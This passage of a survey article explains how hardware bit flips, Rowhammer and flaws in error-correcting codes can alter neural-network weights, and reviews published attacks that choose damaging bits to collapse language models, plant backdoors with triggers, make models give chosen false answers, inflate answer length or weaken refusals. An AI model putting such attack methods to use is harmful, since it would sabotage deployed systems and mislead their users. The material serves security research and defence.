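# Bit flips and hardware faults that change neural network weights in operation

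## How weights are stored and how hardware can change them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. The developer saves the weights to a file, and a machine that loads the file can run the network. A language model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 112 billion bits. Each bit is stored physically, usually as a tiny electric charge in a memory chip, and this storage can fail. A bit flip occurs when a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, without any program having written the new value.

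Cosmic rays and ageing circuits can flip bits by accident. In a bit-flip attack, somebody deliberately changes chosen bits in a model's memory to alter its behaviour. Processors can also miscalculate when every stored bit is correct. All of these errors can go undetected. This matters for AI safety because developers and outside evaluators test a model on particular machines for a limited time, and the same weights then run on many other machines for months. The test results apply to a deployed copy only if it still computes what the tested copy did.

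### From the file to the arithmetic

A weight is first stored in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights on disk. During training, the checkpoint also holds whatever the program needs to resume. When a server starts the model, it copies the weight into main memory and then into the memory of a GPU, the graphics processor that does most neural-network arithmetic. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which reports an attack on the memory of one GPU, describes the layout. Desktop cards and some server cards use GDDR memory, while other server GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another. Two levels of cache, small fast stores for recently used data, sit between this memory and the arithmetic units. On one consumer card, a read from the nearer cache takes about 20 nanoseconds and a read from memory takes about 300.

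A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the GPU rereads weights from its memory for each token. The model's output therefore depends on the copy of the weights in GPU memory. That copy may stay there for weeks, and the GPU may read it many times a second.

An error can enter at any of these stops. Operators can detect damage on disk or in transfer by comparing the file against a checksum, a short number computed from its contents, but that check doesn't cover errors that occur after loading. Main memory and GPU memory hold the weight longest, so a flip has the most time to occur there. Servers usually protect both with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware detect and repair some flips. However, Lin and colleagues note that large cloud providers let customers switch ECC off on GPUs, where it can reduce speed and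 capacity. A flip in a cache damages only a temporary copy, which the GPU eventually discards, while the original in memory remains correct. The arithmetic units usually have nothing to check a result against, so a wrong product can't be distinguished from a correct one.

### How long the damage lasts

Studies of these faults deal with three different situations, and a result from one does not carry over to another without an argument.

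If a stored weight changes while the model is in service, the model uses the wrong value in every answer that depends on that weight until somebody reloads the weights from a good file. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies on this persistence. The attack makes a model produce needlessly long answers, and one successful change to the weights affects all later queries. Memory chips refresh their contents many times a second, which doesn't correct the error because the chip reads the wrong value and writes it back.

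A computation can also go wrong while the stored weights remain correct. In the simplest case, one multiplication gives a wrong result, which makes one activation (an intermediate number that the network computes from its input) wrong, and the next pass through the network is unaffected. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool that injects both kinds of fault into language models, altering either a weight just before the model uses it or an activation just after the model computes it. During text generation, one wrong activation can affect the rest of an answer, because the model takes each token it produces as input for the next and keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in a store called the KV cache. The effect normally ends with the conversation, and the stored weights don't change.

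Reloading the weights fixes one that has changed, but a chip with a damaged multiplier will keep producing errors even when the weights are correct.

During training, a computation error can turn into a weight error. Each training step computes a gradient *g*, which gives the direction and amount by which a weight should change, and in the simplest scheme updates the weight as

*w*(new) = *w* − *ηg*,

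where *η* is a small step size. If the hardware gets *g* wrong, the new weight is wrong too, and every later step starts from it. Large training runs also split the data among many GPUs that hold copies of the model and then combine their gradients, so an error on one chip can reach all the copies. The next checkpoint saves the result. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study from the technology company ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describe training runs that carried on after such errors and produced corrupted checkpoints. Here reloading brings the error back. A checksum is no use either, because the operator computes it from weights that were wrong already. Further training may or may not wash the error out, and only experiments can settle that.

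Many studies examine one situation and assume the others can be ignored. *ReaLM* (2025), a proposal for protecting language models in use, considers only short-lived computation errors. It excludes memory faults and permanent faults, and its reasons are that ECC handles the former effectively and that the latter are fairly easy to detect. These assumptions are reasonable for limiting a study, but both have exceptions as general claims about hardware.

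### What one flip does to a number

How much harm a flip does depends on which bit it hits and on how the machine encodes the weight. Three of the common formats (FP32, FP16 and BF16) are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign *s*, a group of bits gives the exponent *e*, and the remaining *m* bits give the fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers the value is

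(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − *b*) × (1 + *f*/2^*m*).

The constant *b* is 15 in FP16 and 127 in the other two. The exponent field holds only non-negative integers, and subtracting *b* lets it represent negative powers of two as well.

| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | 0.02 after a flip of the top exponent bit | 0.02 after a flip of the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 6.8 × 10^36 | differs in the ninth decimal place |
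| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 6.8 × 10^36 | about 0.0201 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | about 1,311 | about 0.01999 |

The middle column is easy to check by hand. A weight of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2^−6. FP16 stores the exponent −6 as 9, which is 01001 in five bits. Flipping the leading 0 gives 11001, which is 25 and represents 2^10. This adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. In BF16, the exponent field has eight bits and its top bit is worth 128, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit barely changes the weight.

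INT8 has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, and the software multiplies that number by a scale that many weights share. The top bit counts as −128. The number 25 is 00011001; with the top bit flipped it becomes 10011001, which is 25 − 128 = −103. Suppose the scale is 0.0008, so that 25 stands for a weight of 0.02. The damaged weight is then −0.0824. That has the wrong sign and is four times too large, but it's a modest error next to 1,311, and no single flip in this encoding can move the weight by more than 128 steps of the scale, here about 0.10. (The scale itself is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there would disturb every weight that shares it.)

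An exponent flip can enlarge a weight only up to a limit, because a pattern whose exponent bits are all 1 no longer encodes an ordinary number. It means infinity if the fraction is zero and otherwise "not a number" (NaN), the marker for undefined results. For example, the exponent field of 1.5 in FP32 holds 127, or 01111111, and flipping the top bit gives 11111111. Because the fraction of 1.5 is not zero, the result is NaN. The Groundhog paper, by Lin and colleagues, mistakenly gives it as about 3.1 × 10^38. Nearly any calculation that includes a NaN returns NaN, and software can test for it easily, so a top-exponent flip in a weight between 1 and 2 is among the easier ones to notice. Weights of 2 and above already have a 1 in that position, so the flip shrinks them to almost nothing.

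Huang and colleagues measured how the effect of a bit flip depends on its position in FP16 activations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini model scored about 63% when the flip hit the top exponent bit and above 80% for every other position. These were computation faults, so the results are better evidence about the number format than about lasting damage to weights. The same study ranks integers as the most robust encoding, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. FP32 and BF16 have identical exponent fields. FP32 probably ranks higher because a random flip lands in its exponent a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in BF16, so it would not have this advantage against an attacker who can choose the bit.

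### Memory cells, Rowhammer and target row refresh

Main memory and GPU memory both consist of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell has a transistor and a capacitor, whose charge represents a 0 or a 1. The cells form rows, and the rows form blocks called banks. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical row size of 8 kilobytes for DDR4, a common generation of server memory. That is enough for about 4,000 16-bit weights. To read anything from a row, the memory controller has to activate the whole row, which connects its cells to a buffer.

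The charge leaks away by itself, so the controller regularly sends refresh commands. On each command, the chip recharges some of its rows. In DDR4, every row must be recharged at least once every 64 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds on the GPU card in the GPUHammer experiments.

Activating a row also drains a little charge from the rows next to it, because the cells are close enough to interact electrically. Normally the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program activates the same row often enough within one refresh period, some cells in a neighbouring row lose so much charge that they read as the opposite value. This effect is called Rowhammer, and *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues) dates it to 2014. It is a security problem as well as a reliability problem because a program can change a row it never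 accesses, and on a shared machine that row may belong to another user.

Newer memory has tended to be more vulnerable. *GPUHammer* collects published thresholds for the number of activations needed to cause a first flip: 139,000 in DDR3 chips, about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type for mobile devices. A bank on the GPU tested in the paper allows roughly 500,000 activations in one refresh period. An attacker still can't flip whichever bit they choose. Kamadan and colleagues stress that the weak cells lie in different places on every memory module, so the attacker has to find them first and then get the victim's data to land on them. Once found, a weak cell tends to flip again under the same treatment.

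Manufacturers responded with target row refresh (TRR). Logic in the memory tracks rows that a program activates heavily, and when a refresh command arrives, the chip also recharges the neighbours of a tracked row before their bits can flip. The tracking is the weak point, because an exact count for every row takes space, so chips sample the activations or keep a short table instead. Kamadan and colleagues analysed 30 server modules from the manufacturer Hynix and found that each bank could track only one row at a time, and that only every second or fourth refresh command could trigger the extra recharging. Patterns that use many rows can overflow a small tracker, and patterns timed around the refresh commands can avoid being sampled. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has since specified stronger schemes, including a counter for every row. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no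 commercial system that had adopted them.

### Error-correcting codes and their limits

ECC detects memory errors after they occur. For every 64 bits of data, ordinary server memory stores 8 check bits, which the memory controller computes from the data by a fixed rule. The data and check bits together form a code word. Only one in 256 of the possible 72-bit patterns is a valid code word, so the controller can detect most errors when it reads the pattern back.

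How many flipped bits the controller can repair depends on the code's distance, the smallest number of positions in which two valid code words differ. For example, a code that stores a single bit four times has only two valid words, 0000 and 1111, so its distance is four. If one bit of 0000 flips and the controller reads 0001, it correctly restores the nearest valid word, 0000. If two bits flip and it reads 0011, both valid words are equally near, so it can report an error but cannot fix it. If three bits flip and it reads 0111, the nearest valid word is 1111, so it changes the data to 1111 and logs a successful repair, although all four bits are now wrong. If all four bits flip, it reads a valid word and detects no error.

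Server memory commonly uses a code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two, known as SEC-DED. It uses far fewer spare bits than the toy code but has the same weakness. Cojocar and colleagues explain that the basic Hamming code has distance three and would wrongly "correct" some double errors because it can't distinguish them from single ones. Designers therefore add one more parity bit, which shows whether the number of flips is odd or even. If the number is odd, the controller makes a repair. If it is even and there are other signs of damage, the controller reports an error. Because three is also odd, the controller can mistake three flips for one and change a fourth bit, producing a valid word that was never stored. In general, a code of distance *d* can detect up to *d* − 1 flips, or correct up to half that number, rounded down.

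ECC protects strongly against accidental errors, because three independent flips in the same 72 bits between one read and the next are extremely unlikely. Rowhammer is more likely to cause three, since its flips cluster and the attacker can repeat the attempt, but ECC still makes the attack much harder. Two flips in one word will usually crash the machine, causing a possibly costly outage rather than silently altering the model.

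In some servers, two bit flips can be enough to make error correction produce wrong data that passes as valid, while the textbook code takes at least three. Kamadan and colleagues worked out the code in two generations of Intel server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake. It covers 512 data bits at once and can rebuild the output of an entire failed memory chip, a feature meant for machines that must not go down. But at certain positions, two flips in different chips produce the same pattern in the check bits as the failure of a third chip. The controller then changes the healthy third chip's bits, leaving a valid but wrong code word.

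According to NVIDIA, its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can correct single-bit memory errors, take bad rows of memory out of use, and keep an uncorrectable error from reaching unaffected programs. These features protect data in memory, but multiplications have no check bits of this kind.

### Radiation, defects, wear and silence

When a radiation particle flips a bit, it disturbs a charge or signal in the chip but leaves the hardware undamaged, so running the same computation again gives the right answer. A manufacturing defect is present from the start. Wear develops later, as heavy use slowly changes a circuit's electrical properties, and a chip that passed all its tests starts producing errors.

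Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's production machines and concluded that wear was the most likely cause. Most of the faults appeared after the chips had gone into service, and an affected chip's error rate usually rose over time. The vendor's analysis suggested that resistance in the computing circuits had drifted. The machines' memory had ECC, but the ECC error counts did not correlate with the faults.

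Such a chip does not fit well into the usual division between transient and permanent errors, because it may fail only in certain operations, on certain input values, and only some of the time. *ReaLM* assumes that permanent errors are easy to detect. This is true of a unit that is always wrong but not of these chips, since ByteDance found that the standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

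Engineers also classify faults by the signal they give. In a crash, the program stops abnormally. In a detected error, hardware or software detects the fault and halts the work, as when ECC reports two wrong bits. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that the hardware produces without any error signal, whatever the cause. Sources of SDC include a worn multiplier that returns a wrong product and a memory controller whose error correction responds to three flipped bits by flipping a fourth.

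An engineer can find it hard to tell whether the label applies. In one of the ByteDance cases, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among the parts of a model, and the hardware reported nothing. The program crashed several lines later because two arrays no longer matched in size. The Zheng team's engineers saw an ordinary crash with an error message that pointed to correct code, and engineers usually start by looking for a software bug when they see such a message.

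## Simulated attacks that search for the most damaging bits

A worn chip corrupts whichever numbers pass through it, but an attacker would want to choose which numbers to corrupt. Researchers have spent years working out which choices do the most harm. Most of their studies simulate the attack in software, without disturbing a memory chip. The researchers load a model, work out which bits matter most, invert them, and run ordinary benchmarks on the altered copy. This method assumes that an attacker can flip any bit of the model, wherever it sits in memory.

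### How gradients rank bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, introduced the search method that many later papers adapt. They attacked image classifiers with integer weights, mostly 8-bit, because floating-point ones were too easy to break. In a floating-point version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they made one randomly picked weight far larger by flipping its top exponent bit, and the network stopped working. A bit flip can't enlarge an integer weight that much, so an attacker has to search for the bits that do the most damage.

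The search starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Training lowers the loss, and the attacker wants to raise it. Write *B* for the stored bits of the weights, *B′* for the altered bits, *x* for a batch of sample inputs and *t* for the outputs of the undamaged network. The attacker looks for the *B′* that makes

*L*(*f*(*x*; *B′*), *t*) − *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*), *t*)

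as large as possible while differing from *B* in no more than a set number of bits. Because *t* comes from the network itself, the attacker needs no labels and no training data. A few hundred sample images will do, and in one test 16 were enough.

ResNet-18 has 93.5 million weight bits at 8 bits per weight, so trying each of them would take 93.5 million runs of the network for every flip. The gradient provides a shortcut. An 8-bit weight has the value

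*w* = *Δ* × (−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + … + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀),

where *Δ* is the scale that the layer's weights share. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a bit is the gradient with respect to the weight, multiplied by *Δ* and by the bit's place value. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, therefore yields an estimate for every bit at once. A bit ranks high if the loss responds strongly to its weight and if the bit has a large place value.

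The most damaging bit also depends on the sign of the gradient. The INT8 weight of 0.02 in the earlier example has the bits 00011001. If the loss rises when this weight falls, flipping the top bit does the most damage, because it makes the weight negative. If the loss rises when the weight grows, that flip would tend to improve the network. Flipping the next bit, which is worth 64, does more damage because it raises the weight to 0.0712.

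A gradient reliably estimates the change in loss only when a weight changes slightly, and flipping a high-order bit changes it a lot. Rakin and colleagues therefore test the estimates by flipping the highest-ranked bit in each layer, one layer at a time. They run the sample images, record the loss and restore the bit before moving to the next layer. They then keep the flip that raised the loss most. Because this changes the network, they recompute the gradients before searching for the next flip.

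In five trials, a median of 13 flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where guessing would also give 0.1%. ResNet-50, with about twice as many weights, needed 11 flips, and an older network, AlexNet, needed 17 out of 489 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. Random flips do less damage because seven in eight miss the top bit of a weight, and most of the weights they hit have little influence on the loss.

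The contrast between chosen and random flips therefore applies to integer weights. In the floating-point ResNet-18, the attacker had to choose the bit position but could pick the weight at random.

The damage also depended on which layer the flips were in. In VGG-16, another classifier, 20 flips confined to the first layer cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to 10%, the level of guessing. Twenty flips confined to the last layer left it at about 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers, but they caution that this may be too simple, because in ResNets the search spread its flips fairly evenly across layers. They also tried to harden a network by training it with one attacked bit in every batch. This didn't help, which they attribute to the many vulnerable bits that remained.

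### One flip in a language model

Language models have hundreds of times more weights than these classifiers, and researchers had some reason to expect the extra weights to make them more resistant to bit flips. One early attack on language models flipped only sign bits. After 500 flips, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights still scored 94% on SST-2, a test of labeling film reviews as positive or negative.

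Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, brought the same model to zero on that test with one flip. Their method starts from a practical problem with floating-point weights. A search that simply follows the gradient tends to pick top exponent bits, which produce enormous numbers, and the program then stops with a numerical error. When they ran such a search on the Qwen model, it broke off after four flips with accuracy still at 73%. So they admit only flips that leave the weight between the smallest and largest values already present in its layer, and they score each weight by

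|∂*L*/∂*w*| × (the largest change that an admissible flip can make to *w*).

Suppose, for example, that a layer's weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight of 0.5 gives 32,768, which the rule excludes. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which goes into the score.

The paper calls such flips "sneaky" because a check for out-of-range weights would miss them. A weight can still change a lot under this restriction. For example, flipping one of the lower exponent bits of a BF16 weight of 0.02 can raise it to about 0.32, which is sixteen times larger but still well inside a range of −1 to 1.

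The range also speeds up the search, because no flip can change a weight by more than the full width of its layer's range. Multiplying the gradient by that width gives an upper limit on the score. Guo and colleagues go through the weights in each layer from the largest gradient down and stop once the limit falls below the hundredth-highest score found so far. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. They then test each of the top 100 candidates on 100 questions and keep the most damaging one. The search took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU.

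Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on SST-2 and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In BF16, a single flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and test. In INT8, a single flip in an integer weight pushed accuracy below the level of guessing in 11 of the 14. The software that converts these models to INT8 leaves some small groups of numbers in floating point, and when Guo and colleagues allowed flips there too, all 14 attacks succeeded with one flip.

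A score of zero on four-option questions is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model has stopped producing usable answers. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, confirms this, describing the output after attacks of this kind as nonsensical and easy for users to detect.

The damage extended to tests that the search had not used. One flip chosen on MMLU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 79% to 32% on ARC-Easy, which contains science questions. The attacker needs the model's architecture and weights and enough hardware to compute gradients. The published figures are the best of three runs, with 100 questions for each test. Sampling error can't explain a fall from 77% to zero, but it makes finer comparisons between models doubtful.

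Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, also report single-flip failures, in Qwen and DeepSeek models saved as .gguf files, a format that people use to run compressed models on their own machines. They rank a bit by how far its flip shifts the model's probabilities for the next words, averaged over many inputs:

*SE*(*i*) = average over *x* of *D*_KL( *P*_flipped(*y*|*x*) ‖ *P*(*y*|*x*) ),

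where *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. They sorted the 15 highest-ranked bits by the failure each was meant to cause: factual errors, weak reasoning or harmful content. In the harmful-content group mean accuracy was 0.052, compared with 0.573 for randomly chosen bits.

This is weaker evidence for single flips than the SBFA results. Yan and colleagues describe each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units", so it is hard to tell whether the accuracy figures reflect one flip or hundreds. They also report flipping bits in real memory at around 464 accesses a second. That is about 30 accesses in a 64-millisecond refresh period, while published Rowhammer thresholds are in the thousands of activations, so the figure may count something other than activations. Like SBFA, their search requires the full weights, and the physical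 attack also requires an account on the victim's machine.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether larger models withstand bit flips better, but both results can hold. In the .gguf study, 5,000 flips cut a model with 1.5 billion weights to an accuracy of 0.048 and left one with 70 billion at 0.584. Guo and colleagues found no advantage for larger models. Among the candidates they tried on MMLU, 40 single flips could each break Qwen3-14B, while only 15 could break Qwen3-4B. A large model may have enough spare capacity to tolerate a lot of scattered damage but still depend on certain individual weights.

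### Searching without the victim's weights

Full access to the weights is a realistic assumption for models that anybody can download. But many organisations train an open model further on their own data, as a hospital might with patient records, and keep the result private. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Invisible Hands* that an attacker could still find damaging bits in these private models by studying a public model of the same architecture, without the victim's weights, gradients or data.

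Their search relies on the fact that a few activations in language models are far larger than the rest. For each layer they measure the spread of the incoming and outgoing activations, and they pick the layer where the spread changes most, which is the second layer in Llama 2 7B. They score each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the overall size of the activations it receives. They then flip the top bits of the highest-scoring weights, one at a time, in the public copy and record the positions that do the most damage. The method computes no gradients, which they estimate halves the memory needed to search an 8-billion-weight model, from 68 to 34 gigabytes.

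The attack was tested on six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, one flip raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.8 to 665 and lowered the MMLU score from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing. The attack used three flips on a 4-bit DeepSeek model, 12 on Llama 2 13B, and 24 on Mistral 7B, where perplexity rose only to 139. In the 8-bit models, 16 or fewer flips ruined text generation.

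The experiments support the claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data. Almalky and colleagues ran the search with four different public datasets and got nearly the same positions each time, and flips chosen using ARC-Easy also ruined performance on other tasks. The claim about weights has less support, because the tests vary the task but keep the model the same. A direct test would find the positions in a public model and then flip them in a copy that had been trained further. The attack might well still work, since further training often changes weights only slightly, but the published results don't show whether it would.

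### Answers that don't end

The Groundhog attack, which makes a model produce needlessly long answers, targets mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, many layers contain a set of alternative subnetworks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert,

*s* = *hW* + *b*,

where *h* is the model's internal representation of the token, *W* is the router's table of weights, and *b* is an optional constant for each expert. The highest-scoring experts process the token and the others stay idle. The router holds only a tiny part of the model's weights, yet it determines which of the others come into use.

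A model ends its answer by producing an end marker. Lin and colleagues looked for experts that specialise in this step. For each expert, they took the share of end-marker positions at which the router selects it and subtracted its share at all other positions. A large difference marks an expert that the router rarely selects before the answer is due to end. They then searched the router for bits whose flips would keep that expert from being selected. Because the router's scores depend only on *h*, they could run the model once, save the values of *h* and test every candidate bit against them, which took about 16 seconds per expert.

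The attack used three flips per expert, each in a different router weight, and suppressed between 2 and 40 experts. In GPT-OSS, whose router has the constants *b*, it flipped bits of those constants instead. The attacker needs the model's full weights. The table gives results for AG News, a test in which the model sorts news items by topic, using one of the two expert-selection methods for each model.

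| Model | Experts suppressed | Increase in answer length | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37 | 2,510% | 0.84, 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 0.80, 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 526% | 0.86, 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 38,400% | 0.81, 0.38 |

The attacker wants a model that still classifies the news correctly but then keeps generating text that the customer pays for. Mixtral and GPT-OSS come closest to this. DeepSeek's accuracy collapsed, so its users would notice.

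The paper's title refers to infinite loops, but the experiments stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. Under that limit, the largest increase in answer length, 87,300% for DeepSeek on SST-2, is possible only if the original answers were about one token long. The effect was often much smaller on tasks with longer answers. For example, suppressing 37 experts in Mixtral lengthened its answers by 48% on SQuAD, a test of questions about a given text.

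Choosing which experts to suppress did not always help much either. When Lin and colleagues flipped bits to suppress 16 chosen experts in Phi-3.5, its AG News answers grew by 131%. Switching off 50 random experts by hand made them grow by 215%. The attack on Phi-3.5 with only two experts worked much better, but the results do not show why.

### Backdoors and answers to chosen questions

Users will soon stop trusting a collapsed model. An attack that changes the model's behaviour only in certain cases is harder to notice, and the model could still pass the tests it passed before deployment. The standard example is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

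Attackers usually plant backdoors during training. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, short for Targeted Bit Trojan, showed that flips in a finished network could do the same. They first pick the class that triggered images should end up in and find the inputs to the network's last layer that most affect the score for that class. Next they compute a trigger pattern that drives those inputs to high values. Then they retrain only the corresponding last-layer weights to minimise

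*L*(*f*(*x*), *t*) + *L*(*f*(*x′*), *t′*).

The first term is the loss on ordinary images *x* with their correct labels *t*. The second is the loss on the same images with the trigger added, *x′*, labeled as the attacker's target class *t′*. The attacker retrains their own copy of the network, then compares the old and new weights bit by bit to find which bits to flip in the victim's memory.

An 8-bit ResNet-18 classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before the attack. The results depended on how many weights the attacker changed:

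| Flips | Weights changed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images put in the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 84 | 24 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 413 | 97 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 803 | 188 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

The 84-flip attack highlighted in the paper's abstract lowers ordinary accuracy by almost ten points, a drop that a routine test would reveal. Hiding the backdoor takes several hundred flips. Results also depend on the target class. With 150 altered weights, Rakin and colleagues kept ordinary accuracy at 91.7% and redirected 99% of triggered images for one class, but got about 81% on both measures for another. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the attack lowered a different network's accuracy on ordinary images from 99.6% to 73.9%. The attacker must know the weights, have some sample images, and be able to put the trigger, which covers about a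 tenth of the picture, into the images that the victim classifies.

Hundreds of bit flips are hard to achieve with Rowhammer. In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues reported an attack called OneFlip in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection: One Bit Flip Is Sufficient for Backdooring DNNs* (deep neural networks).

The arithmetic of the last layer helps explain how one flip could be enough to create a backdoor that barely affects ordinary inputs. A classifier's score for a class is a sum of products, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …, where each *h* is an activation from the layer before. One flip can't change an 8-bit weight by much, so a backdoor in an 8-bit network has to spread over many weights. A floating-point weight can change by a larger factor. Suppose, for illustration, that one weight goes from 0.02 to 0.32 and that its activation is usually about 0.1. The score then shifts by 0.03, which will seldom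 change the answer. If a trigger pushes that activation to 10, the altered weight adds 3.2 to the score instead of 0.2, and the attacker's class may well win.

TFL, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, applies the idea of selective damage to language models. It needs no trigger. The attacker picks certain questions and the false answers that the model should give to them. Where SBFA looked for flips that raise the overall loss, TFL looks for flips that lower

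−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the *N* tokens of the false answer and *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each. The search takes the 100 highest-scoring candidates, as SBFA does, but then compares how much each one promotes the false answer with how much it harms performance on unrelated text or questions. It keeps the flip with the best balance, recomputes everything and continues until the model gives the false answers or the search reaches 50 flips. Again the attacker needs the full weights and gradients.

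Guo and colleagues chose two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain in the world. After 3 or 4 bit flips, Qwen3-8B's answers were William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo. The attack took 7 flips on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights and 13 or 14 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The attack needed fewer flips because the models already gave the false answers a fairly high probability. Making Qwen3-8B name Harrison took one flip, while making it name "Sakiko", a Japanese given name unrelated to the question, took eight. Making it give two such unrelated answers took 32 flips and did more damage to its other abilities. Its score on DROP, a reading test, was 0.52 instead of 0.76.

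TFL may do more unintended damage than the paper suggests. The main results omit scores for the unmodified models, which makes the side effects hard to judge, but they include scores for the same models after other published attacks. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.36 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, after TFL, and 0.61 or higher after one of the other attacks. The gap was nearly as large for Qwen and DeepSeek. If the researchers scored all the models in the same way, the models also lost a good deal of other factual knowledge from the flips that changed two answers. Scores on school mathematics held up better, at 0.81 to 0.85 for Qwen.

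Other published work reports that small numbers of flips can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

### From a chosen bit to a weak memory cell

Software simulations are as good as hardware attacks for finding out what a changed bit does to a model. The altered weight has the same value whether a researcher's program or a Rowhammer attack flipped the bit, and the model computes the same outputs from it. The simulations therefore show that changing one bit in billions can be enough to ruin a model. The number of flips that a search reports is only an upper limit on the number needed, because a better search may find an attack that needs fewer. An earlier method needed three flips to reduce the MMLU score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B to zero, and SBFA needed one. A sufficient single flip may likewise exist in the three INT8 cases where SBFA found none.

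The simulations do not test whether an attacker could flip the chosen bits in a real machine's memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, call the assumption that the attacker can do so "ideal bit targeting". They state that they use it to measure the worst case and do not claim that anybody could carry out the whole attack. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no hardware attack either. They add that operators often split large models across several GPUs, each of which may hold its own copy of the router. The attacker would then have to make the same flips in every copy or corrupt the file data from which the copies load.

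To flip a chosen bit with Rowhammer, an attacker has to place it on a weak memory cell, and a given cell tends to flip in only one direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Operating systems store data in blocks called pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and a bit keeps its position within its page wherever the page is placed in memory. The attacker therefore needs a page of physical memory with a weak cell that is at the right position and flips in the right direction. *DeepHammer* (2020), a Rowhammer attack on real memory, checks each candidate bit against a map of the machine's weak cells during its search and skips the bit if no page matches.

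For the TFL experiments, Guo and colleagues mapped the bits that Rowhammer could flip in a test machine's memory. They found 5,490,033, split almost evenly between flips from 0 to 1 and flips from 1 to 0. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bit positions. If these bits were spread evenly across the positions, each position would be flippable in about 167 pages, and an attacker who wanted to flip it in a particular direction would have about 84 pages to choose from.

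The same figures show why several flips are harder to produce than one. If the map covers the machine's two 4-gigabyte modules, which together hold about 2.1 million pages, an average page has two or three weak cells, so some pages will have flips that the attacker didn't want. If two of the wanted flips are in the same page, the attacker needs a page with weak cells in both of the right places, which is far rarer than a page with one. The attacker also needs every flip to succeed. If each has a 90% chance, a set of 14 would all succeed on the first attempt only 23% of the time, and nobody has tested what an incomplete set from TFL does to a model.

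The researchers tested mainly on a desktop computer with DDR3, an old type of memory, and also tried one DDR4 module. They ran their search on A100 GPUs, but a map of weak cells in DDR3 modules doesn't show which cells are weak in those GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. They report no separate accuracy figures for a model whose bits they had flipped with Rowhammer.

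## Rowhammer attacks carried out on real memory

On real hardware, an attacker has to map the weak cells of a particular memory chip, get the operating system to load the right part of the model onto them, and tolerate any other bits that flip nearby.

### Sparse cells and unwanted flips

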